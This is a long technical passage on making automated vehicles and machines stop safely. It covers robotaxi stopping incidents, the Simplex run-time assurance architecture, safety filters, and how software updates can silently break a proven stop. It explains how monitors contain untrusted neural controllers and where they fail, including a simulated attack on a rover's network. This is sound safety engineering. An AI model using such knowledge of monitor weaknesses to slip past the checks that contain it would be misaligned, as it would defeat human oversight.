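The type of stop matters on a bend. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If it keeps its wheels straight on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, it drifts about 2.6 metres sideways relative to the lane. A car of ordinary width has less than a metre to spare on each side, so it ends up partly in the next lane or off the road. The shoulder stop avoids this but needs the most working equipment, and a badly damaged car may be capable only of the straight stop.

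The ISO standard does not cover how the car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard and still begin its stop too late.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state, and that ISO's documents are inconsistent on this. A draft standard equated the two, while a technical report distinguished them.

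*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulations mentioned earlier, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a stop in front of another vehicle. Each simulation starts from one of about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another, taken from drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road. The driver behind reacts after a set delay and then brakes at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well short of the maximum.

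| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes equally hard | Collisions if the front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

A more detailed model of the driver behind gave even higher percentages at the longer reaction times. These percentages are shares of the chosen scenes and do not predict crash rates. Many scenes are successive frames of the same two vehicles, and the simulation ignores how often connections fail. The simulation does show that hard braking is dangerous at following distances drivers actually keep. Gentler braking helps the driver behind but doubles the braking distance, so the car may hit something in front or drift out of its lane.

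In their later paper on remotely operated cars, Brettin and colleagues describe a problem that can arise when an automated car asks for help. The car reaches roadworks it cannot handle, and a remote operator begins to drive it through, but the connection degrades halfway. The operator can no longer steer the car to a good stopping place, and the automated system may not be able to either, because it is already outside the conditions it was designed for. Brettin and colleagues also argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", since any manoeuvre may end well.

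Evidence from real streets is less systematic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly reported incidents and sorts them by whether the weakness was in perceiving the scene, planning a response or controlling the vehicle. In Austin in March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the roadway near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to recognise people with authority over the road and respond to their gestures and spoken instructions.

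Their collection shows that bad stops happen, but not how often. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. The collection also mixes different problems. One entry concerns a delivery robot, and others concern cars that drove through emergency scenes or away from police when they should have stopped.

### Moving again

Someone eventually has to move a stopped car, and this can be more dangerous than leaving it where it is. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) studied this step for privately owned cars. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including power failures, flash ice and changed conditions that no update had taken into account. For five of these, groups of up to eight knowledgeable participants built "scenario trees". They started from the cause of the stop and asked yes-or-no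 questions, such as whether the radio link still worked, until each branch reached an outcome.

In most of the cases Kröger and Brettin examined, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach the stopped condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Many branches of their trees ended with the car returning to the road for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. They also found that European rules let a car leave its stopped condition only after a check that the cause of the stop has gone, but give no procedure for a car whose fault remains. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in a motorway lane and moving it when it might swerve or lose its connection. Both options may be unacceptable. The trees carry no probabilities, so they don't show how common such dilemmas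 are.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car's software moved the car after a collision when it should have stayed still. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the car, which belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 7 miles per hour. According to Cruise's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change the software.

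Tandon and colleagues include the dragging among their stopping incidents, but the car caused the further injury by moving after it had stopped. Although engineers generally prefer a car to stop at the roadside rather than in a lane, this one should have stayed where it was because a person was underneath it.

### Fleets that stop together

A single stopped car is usually a nuisance, but many cars can stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stopped across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once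 that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road for answers.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at 25 a minute, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Each stationary car also adds to the congestion around the others. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, published a commentary pointing out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another.

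The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a count of stoppages rather than cars, since Waymo operated only hundreds of robotaxis in the city, according to Fortune (2025). ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The agency also recorded at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

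Many of these stops may not have been minimal risk manoeuvres under ISO's definition, which excludes temporary stops by a car that can still drive. A rule that covered only those manoeuvres could miss a car waiting for confirmation in the middle of a junction. Waymo responded with an update that gives the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update changes when the cars stop, and cars that request confirmation less often rely more on their own software.

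In another mass stop, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly halted in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

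Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The police had reported a suspected system fault and no injuries. If the column is right, the cars stopped when their link failed, as a radio-controlled machine in a factory should. Stopping protects people in a warehouse, but on an elevated road at night it left a hundred stationary cars in traffic. China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for months before resuming them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft Chinese national standard would require a car to handle a lost connection with its own on-board systems.

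Smaller groups of cars have stopped for other reasons. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

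### The best option left

A poor stop may still be better than carrying on. Brettin and colleagues found many rear-end collisions in their simulations, but they still call it unsafe for a remotely driven car to continue after losing its driver. A car that drives through a dark junction without being sure the way is clear may kill someone, whereas a stationary one usually causes delay. Crews should normally continue a take-off above V1, but if the aircraft clearly cannot fly, they should brake, because running off the runway is better than crashing after take-off. Incident reports also seldom show what would have happened had the vehicle kept going.

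This is a good answer for the moment of failure, when the system has to choose from whatever is available. It is a weaker defence of the design, because somebody decided earlier to let the car drive where only a bad stop would be available. Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest that a car should not enter a stretch of road, even one it can drive well, unless it could make an acceptable stop there. Brettin and colleagues propose the same limit for remotely operated cars, with a dedicated system for the stopping manoeuvre, so that safety no longer depends on a perfect radio link. This limit reduces the service area and might, for example, exclude a motorway without a hard shoulder.

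### Writing the requirement

For each situation, the specification for any of these systems has to name an acceptable final state and a time limit for reaching it. The system must then stay in that state until someone releases it or the situation changes. "The vehicle shall stop on command" is not an adequate specification because it leaves these out. A system is fail-safe only for particular faults and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as cited by Stolte and colleagues, only in a stated situation. The same limits apply to whether a stop is safe.

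For the warehouse vehicle, part of the specification might look like this:

| Situation when the command comes | Required state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| In an empty aisle, load lowered | Stationary, brakes on | 2.3 seconds |
| On a ramp, load raised | Stationary, brakes on, load lowered | 10 seconds |
| In front of a fire exit during an alarm | Stationary, clear of the exit | 15 seconds |
| Touching or trapping a person | Stationary, no further movement | At once |

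The last two rows conflict if the vehicle has trapped someone in front of the fire exit, so the specification needs an order of priority. The designer also has to choose a default for situations that nobody listed. Standing still is probably the best default for this vehicle, but it would be a poor one for a pump delivering noradrenaline.

A longer table also makes the stop depend on more equipment. The red button can cut power to the motors without information about the vehicle's location, but it can produce only one final state. To move clear of a fire exit, the vehicle has to detect that it is in front of one and check that nobody is underneath. If it uses the neural network to do this, retraining the network can change which row the vehicle follows. Cruise's car followed a rule that made sense for a side impact, but its software had misclassified the collision.

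## How can a controller be updated without losing the safe fallback?

The maker of the warehouse vehicle cannot prove much about each retrained network, and thorough tests in every customer's warehouse would take longer than the few weeks between releases. The maker can instead build the vehicle so that its safety does not depend on the network. A second, much simpler controller can stop the vehicle safely, and a monitor gives it control before the network can take the vehicle into a situation that the simple controller could not handle. The maker can then replace the network freely, as long as it does not change the monitor or the simple controller.

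Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is a form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted part checks an untrusted one during operation. Most recent work uses Simplex to contain neural networks, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University devised it in the 1990s so that factories could change their control software without stopping the machinery.

### A design made for upgrades

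*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) opens with an anecdote from industry. A research department had shown in a pilot plant that it could raise a product's yield and quality. The change to the control program was small, but the line manager refused to install it. The technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down and cost thousands of dollars.

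Extra computers do not solve this, because of what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". Suppose three computers vote on every command. If the engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it, and the upgrade has no effect however good it is. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the one still running the old program.

One solution is to monitor the machine's behavior instead of comparing the computers' outputs. The programs can then differ, provided that the one in control keeps the machine within agreed limits. In a version with three computers, one leads and the others monitor it. If they detect that the leader has broken the limits, another computer takes over within two sampling periods. A single upgraded computer can therefore lead and improve the control, and another replaces it if the upgrade causes it to break the limits.

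A new program first runs beside the old one and receives the same live measurements, while the system monitors the new program's output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system turns the old program off and switches to the new one. For machines that are not fail-safe, Sha and colleagues add a "safety unit", a trusted controller that the other programs have to communicate through, so that a new program cannot bypass it. The safety unit can also have higher priority on the processor, so that a new program stuck in a loop cannot use up the computing time the safety unit needs.

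Sha and colleagues demonstrated the system on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright and that falls over as soon as control lapses. Members of the audience could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not worsen it. With three computers, even someone with full administrator rights on one of them could not degrade it. A few years later Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the design to vapour deposition, an industrial process that chip makers use to lay down thin films. Both were developers' demonstrations rather than controlled trials, though letting the audience insert bugs made the pendulum demonstration fairly demanding.

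### Recoverable states

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the vehicle leaves the recoverable states, which are those from which the backup controller can certainly keep it safe. Waiting until something unsafe happens would be too late. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second towards a rack one centimetre away has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a compact definition. Let s be the system's state, such as its position and speed, and let f(s, a) be its state one control period later if it carries out action a. Let β(s) be the action the backup controller would choose, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is then the largest set of states for which

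- no state in R is also in U, and
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

The second condition makes the set self-sustaining, since the backup controller can go on acting for ever without leaving it.

Engineers can rarely find R exactly, so they look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(s) that behaves like the energy of a swinging object with friction. V is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls while the backup is in control. If V starts below some value c, it therefore stays below c. The states with V(s) < c form a "level set", and if c is small enough that this set contains no unsafe states, engineers can use it as the recoverable set. For a pendulum, V is typically a weighted sum of squares and products of the angles and speeds, written sᵀPs. The level set is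 then an ellipsoid, and the monitor can check whether a state is inside it with a handful of multiplications.

The other common method is reachability analysis. A computer takes a small block of states and calculates, with bounds on every error, everywhere the backup might take the system from there. If all those paths avoid the unsafe states and end inside a known level set, the block is added to the recoverable set. This method can capture irregularly shaped regions that an ellipsoid would miss, but it is slow. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to analyze one backup controller for a small robot, so they did the analysis before the robot drove.

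The switching rule follows directly. The network's action a goes through only if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

### Why the network drops out of the proof

Suppose the system starts in R. In each period, the monitor either lets the network's action through or hands control to the backup. If it lets the action through, the next state is f(s, a), which is in R because the monitor has just checked. If it hands over control, the next state is f(s, β(s)), which is in R by the second condition. Either way the next state is in R, and by the same reasoning so is every later state. Since R contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

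This argument holds however the network chooses its action, even if an over-the-air update has introduced a serious flaw or the network outputs random numbers. Whenever a supervisor presses the stop button, the vehicle is therefore in a state that the backup can handle. The approach also avoids the need to prove anything about the network itself, since such proofs remain very hard for large networks.

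The argument depends on f, β, R and an accurate measurement of s, and the monitor must finish its check on time. An update that alters any of these, for example by permitting heavier loads, requires a new proof. A variant called RSimplex is meant to tolerate some changes in the machine itself. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain that many publications assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, which leaves out most of the difficulty.

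The proof also contains no deadline. A backup that kept the vehicle circling safely for ever would satisfy it, but the vehicle would not be haltable, because being haltable requires reaching a safe state within a bounded time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) adds a deadline by designing backups under which V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every period, which gives a guaranteed recovery time. For a simulated pendulum, deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds gave usable backups, but with a deadline of 1 second the recoverable regions were too small to be useful. The method also works only with linearised models, which treat the machine's response as proportional to the command near one operating point.

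### The warehouse vehicle at 1.6 and 1.5 metres

The warehouse vehicle is driving towards a rack at 2 metres per second. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate it by at most 1 metre per second squared. The backup controller only brakes. The brakes are the quicker ones from the earlier calculation, which engage after 0.1 seconds, decelerate the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared and stop it within 1.2 metres from its current speed. The vehicle is in a recoverable state if the clear distance ahead is at least its stopping distance.

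The monitor cannot wait until only 1.2 metres are left, because the network has control for a whole period between one check and the next. In the worst case it accelerates as hard as it can. The vehicle then covers 0.205 metres during that period and reaches 2.1 metres per second. It covers another 0.21 metres before the brakes engage and 1.10 metres while they slow it down:

0.205 + 0.21 + 1.10 = 1.52 metres.

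The network may therefore keep control for another period with 1.6 metres clear, but with 1.5 metres the backup has to brake at once. The vehicle then stops with 0.3 metres to spare.

If the network accelerates fully from 1.6 metres away, then at the next check the vehicle is moving at 2.1 metres per second with 1.395 metres clear, and it needs 1.31 metres to stop. The vehicle can still stop in time, but might not be able to after another period under the network's control, so the backup brakes and the vehicle stops 8 centimetres from the rack. A network that slowed for one period and then accelerated could bring the vehicle to within about 1 centimetre of the rack. But no retrained network can make the vehicle hit the rack as long as the figures for the motors and brakes are correct.

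With margins this small, slight changes in those figures could break the guarantee. The calculation assumes that the motors stop pushing as soon as the backup takes over. If they kept accelerating the vehicle until the brakes engaged, the total would be 1.63 metres, and 1.6 metres would no longer be enough. New firmware that made the motor drives respond a tenth of a second later could therefore cause a collision, even if the network and the brakes were unchanged.

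A monitor that reads the network's output can wait longer before intervening. If the network commands a steady speed, one more period followed by braking takes 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres, so the monitor need not intervene at 1.5 metres. This avoids some needless braking, but safety then also depends on the motor drives carrying out the command accurately.

### Changing the command instead of the controller

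A safety filter lets the network keep control and corrects its commands. Suppose the vehicle has 1.5 metres clear and the network's command is full acceleration. A Simplex monitor would make it brake. A filter would look for the permissible acceleration closest to the one commanded. One period at acceleration a, followed by braking, takes

1.4 + 0.115a + 0.0025a² metres,

which reaches 1.5 metres when a is about 0.85. The filter would therefore reduce the acceleration from 1 to 0.85 and correct it further as the rack came closer.

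Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh(s),

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. In every period the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command nearest to the network's. As in Simplex, the guarantee does not depend on how the network works.

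Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks. No general method exists for finding h when a machine has complicated dynamics and limited motors and brakes. The optimisation may also take too long, or have no solution when its constraints conflict. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which is called chattering and wears out motors and brakes. However, Jäger and colleagues were arguing for their own Simplex design, and Simplex can chatter too.

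Another option is blending, which mixes the network's commands with the backup controller's and gives the backup more weight as danger approaches. The motion is smoother, but the commands may cancel out. If the network steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it.

### Giving control back

In traditional Simplex, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This suits a vehicle that stops and waits for a technician, but it is a poor response to a single bad command in the middle of a long task.

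Phan and colleagues propose retraining the network while the backup controls the machine. The network continues to receive measurements and produce commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation works out where each command would have led, and the training penalises commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The network regains control when a simulation shows that it would not cause another takeover within a set number of periods. In a simpler version, it regains control once the system is far enough from the switching boundary.

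The penalties were essential. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared training with penalties to replacing each bad action with the backup's and training the network on the replacement. They tested every trained network from the same 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Both training algorithms they tried gave the same result, probably because a network that sees only corrected actions never learns that its own were bad.

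The safety proof does not depend on the network's parameters, so it still applies when they change at every step while the network learns in use.

### A backup with a service record

The best evidence from everyday use comes from fighter aircraft, whose pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose track of where the ground is. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

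The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is close to Simplex, with the pilot as the untrusted main controller and one fixed manoeuvre as the backup. The recoverable states are those from which the manoeuvre would clear the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during training in Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

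The designers prioritized staying out of the pilot's way over preventing every crash, so the system acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. This was probably essential to its success, since pilots tend to switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them.

The saves show that a late takeover can work on real aircraft, with a main controller that nobody can verify and that changes from flight to flight. They are weaker evidence about software updates. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and the manoeuvre depends on a correct map and a correct model of the aircraft. Civil aviation has also taken up the general idea. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for using run-time assurance to contain complex functions in aircraft.

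### Two controllers on one chip

If the neural network and the backup share a computer, a fault in one can disable the other. Separate computers avoid this but add weight and cost. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put both on a single chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. The network ran under Linux in one virtual computer. The monitor, the backup and the connections to the motors were in another, so the network could not reach the motors directly.

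The first machine was a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated sᵀPs, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over when the value reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the value had fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network let it tip further, and the backup stopped it from falling.

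The proof does not strictly cover this pendulum, because it requires the monitor to check the next state, and this monitor checked only the current one, which might already be beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw the problem occur. They also simulated many states along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from all of them. These tests are good evidence that the backup works, but they do not guarantee it. The controller also had little spare time, as the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

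The second machine was a small rover driving along a corridor about 20 metres long. As it neared an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person confirmed it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within a tenth of a second.

The limits for obstacles ahead allowed for the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. The researchers made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused constant stops. They justified the smaller zones partly on the grounds that the network could not output a speed above 1 metre per second. The safety argument therefore depended partly on the network, and an update could remove that limit. In one test, they doubled the network's speed output to imitate an attack. The rover began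 to weave, but the zones limited its speed and it finished the course.

### When the model is wrong

Jäger and colleagues tested the same switching rule first on a model and then on a real delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path while the researchers injected faults into its main controller. Its two backups ran the same path-following program with different settings. Backup A could recover from more states, and backup B generally recovered faster. Using both lets the main controller stray further before a backup has to take over.

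In 4,000 simulated runs with exactly the equations used to calculate the recoverable set, it was enough to predict one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The largest deviation was 0.98 metres. The real robot behaved quite differently:

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation, backup A | Largest deviation, backup B | Largest deviation, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
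| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof was logically sound, but f, its equations for the robot's motion, left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead made up for this by triggering the takeover earlier. However, the researchers found the necessary margin by trial, and a margin that works on one surface may be too small on a wetter one.

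With a 10-period prediction, either backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but using both did not. The violations occurred when the system switched directly to backup B during a recovery. Adding a backup therefore means checking the transitions it introduces.

In a final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban track with a prediction horizon of 12 periods. Over three runs, it needed about one brief takeover per run and strayed at most 0.41 metres, excluding the start and end of each run.

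### Needless takeovers

A cautious monitor will often take over when nothing is wrong. In the warehouse, the vehicle might brake even though the network was about to turn it into an aisle 1.5 metres before the rack. If this happens forty times a day, the warehouse manager will want a smaller margin, and that change of settings can make the monitor useless.

Maderbacher and colleagues reduce the problem by enlarging the recoverable set during operation. After a takeover, the system analyses the state the main controller was heading for. If it can prove that the backup would have recovered from that state, it adds the state to the set and does not intervene there again. If the proof fails, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the set and adds that sequence to the backup as a patch. Because the monitor and the backup now also change during operation, the safety of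 the fallback depends on the program that produces the proofs.

Another approach is to give the monitor better information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design for cars, in which a simple laser-based system detects obstacles that the neural network has missed. Geometry guarantees that the system will find any obstacle tall enough for its distance. But it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car brakes for obstacles it would have passed. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane markings, and was tested in simulation with ten runs for each case.

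| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Earlier design | None | 1 of 10 runs |
| With lane information | None | 7 of 10 runs |

With both safety designs, the car stopped when the obstacle was in its own lane, and the run ended before it completed the route. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the safety layer send information about the missed obstacle to the route planner so that it could plan again. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

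Bansal and colleagues defend letting a safety layer rely on a neural network for lane detection. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, so the design already depends on it, much as it depends on working brakes. They also prove that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector. By their analysis, the risk when both fail is at least as high as in the earlier design. This is a weakness for updates because, in the main tests, a single network trained end to end produced both outputs, so one bad retraining could damage both. The guarantee also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car.

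Chattering has simpler remedies. Besides using two thresholds, as on the pendulum, a designer can set a minimum time for each controller to stay active. Adhikary and Dey keep each backup active for at least two sampling periods. The engineering effort is harder to avoid. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the rover's ports and processors between the two sides by trial and error. The safe side also needed two processor cores and its own stripped-down Linux, which is much more software than a brake command requires.

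All of these designs need a backup simple enough to verify. Braking is enough in a warehouse aisle, but a car on a motorway may have to find the hard shoulder and cross a lane of traffic to reach it, which requires a more complex controller. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by having the system make more extensive checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. With this design, a maker could update the backup as freely as the main controller, but the checking program would have to stay fixed and finish its more extensive checks within every control period.

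## How can an update break a stop that worked before?

The Simplex proof relies on assumptions about how the warehouse vehicle's brakes respond, its scanner's range and how long each check takes. An update can invalidate any of these assumptions without changing the stop code. An engineer who compares the old and new versions of that code will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that the stop still works.

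### Half a metre per second faster

Suppose customers complain that the vehicle is slow, and the maker sends out an update that raises its top speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second. The brakes and the stop code stay as they were. The scanner behind the virtual bumper sees 1.6 metres ahead, which was enough when the vehicle needed 1.2 metres to stop. From the new speed it needs

2.5 × 0.1 + 2.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 + 1.56 = 1.81 metres.

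If a person is standing in the aisle, the scanner detects them at 1.6 metres. The vehicle travels 0.25 metres before its brakes engage, slows over the remaining 1.35 metres and hits the person at 0.9 metres per second, carrying up to a tonne. No component has failed, and a brake test at the old speed would still show a stopping distance of 1.2 metres.

Based on braking alone, the speed limit would be 2.34 metres per second. The Simplex monitor also allows for one more period of full acceleration, which lowers the limit to about 2.06 metres per second. At 2.5 metres per second, the scanner would need a range of 2.2 metres.

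The result depends on how the switching rule sets its threshold. If the monitor uses a fixed threshold of 1.6 metres, calculated for the old speed, it brakes too late. If it calculates the threshold from the measured speed and treats everything beyond the scanner's range as blocked, it brakes whenever the vehicle exceeds 2.06 metres per second. The vehicle would then brake needlessly instead of travelling faster, but nobody would get hurt. The safely limited speed function would also hold the vehicle at 2 metres per second, so the same update would have to raise that limit for the vehicle to go any faster.

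Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Order 8110.49* (2003), unmodified software can normally keep its approval when a company installs it on another aircraft, but it needs a new assessment if that aircraft will use it very differently. The FAA's example is an air data computer from a piston aircraft that stays below 14,500 feet, reinstalled on a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet.

### Time, messages and measurements

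If the monitor shares a processor with the network, a larger network may keep the processor busy when the monitor's next check is due. With checks every 0.1 seconds and a speed of 2 metres per second, each missed check leaves the network in control for another 0.2 metres. Some systems have almost no spare processing time. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, an update that slowed the longest cycle by 1% would have made it miss its deadline. A larger network may also use up the memory that the monitor needs.

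An overloaded processor can also cause errors in other processors. Stellantis (2025), which owns Jeep, told dealers that the battery control processor in about 91,787 Grand Cherokee plug-in hybrids could overload and reset. During some resets, another processor misread a signal from it, and the car could lose propulsion. Whatever caused the overload in those cars, an update that gives a processor more work could have the same effect.

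An update that sends sharper camera images may also delay the supervisor's stop command if both travel over the same wiring, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.4 metres to the stopping distance. Someone may lengthen the time the vehicle waits before treating its radio link as lost, because customers dislike needless stops. If that time goes from one second to three, the vehicle can travel 6 metres after losing its link before it begins to brake.

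Changes to measurements are harder to notice. Dust in a warehouse reflects laser light and causes false alarms, so an update to the scanner's software might discard small or brief reflections. If the filter also discarded reflections from a person's ankle, the monitor would still receive data in the same format, with no sign that anything was missing. The same risk arises if the monitor uses estimates from a neural network that the maker retrains.

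### When the machine no longer matches its model

If a bearing wears or new firmware changes how the motors respond, the monitor keeps using a recoverable set calculated for the original machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, designed a version of Simplex for machines that change through damage. They describe the motion as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the machine's state, u is the command, A and B are known, and f is an unknown part that changes with each failure. An extra component, the uncertainty monitor, compares the machine's actual motion with the motion that Ax + Bu predicts, and smooths the difference to estimate f. The calculation uses whatever command the machine received, so the estimate stays correct even if the main controller's commands are wrong.

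RSimplex applies the usual switching rule and also hands control to the backup if the estimated disturbance exceeds what an undamaged machine could produce. One of the two backups that Wang and colleagues propose subtracts this estimate from its own command. The damaged machine then follows the path of an ideal, undamaged one to within a known error, ε, so the engineers shrink the recoverable set by ε. Tolerating larger changes requires a larger ε, and if ε is large enough, no recoverable states remain.

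Wang and colleagues tested the uncertainty monitor on a simulated aircraft, roughly tripling the unknown disturbances partway through each flight. The monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. They had switched the backup off for these runs, so the figure measures only detection. In a separate simulation of a pendulum on a cart, the backup kept the pendulum within its limits when the friction suddenly increased.

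RSimplex's guarantee requires engineers to know in advance how large f can become. It also assumes that failures don't follow one another too quickly, that the sensors and actuators work, and that only the main controller's software contains faults. Extra friction fits these assumptions well. A heavier load fits less well because it also changes B, which describes how strongly the machine responds to a command and is supposed to stay fixed. Firmware that makes the brakes engage late would probably count as an actuator failure, which the proof excludes. RSimplex therefore helps more with wear and damage than with a bad update.

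### A camera fix that disabled brakes

In spring 2025 Volvo recalled cars whose rear-view camera sometimes showed no image when the driver reversed. According to Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025), the recall covered 413,151 cars in the United States and 40,673 in Canada, and the remedy was software version 3.5.14. That version also affected the brake control module, and in some plug-in hybrids and electric cars it could disable the brakes.

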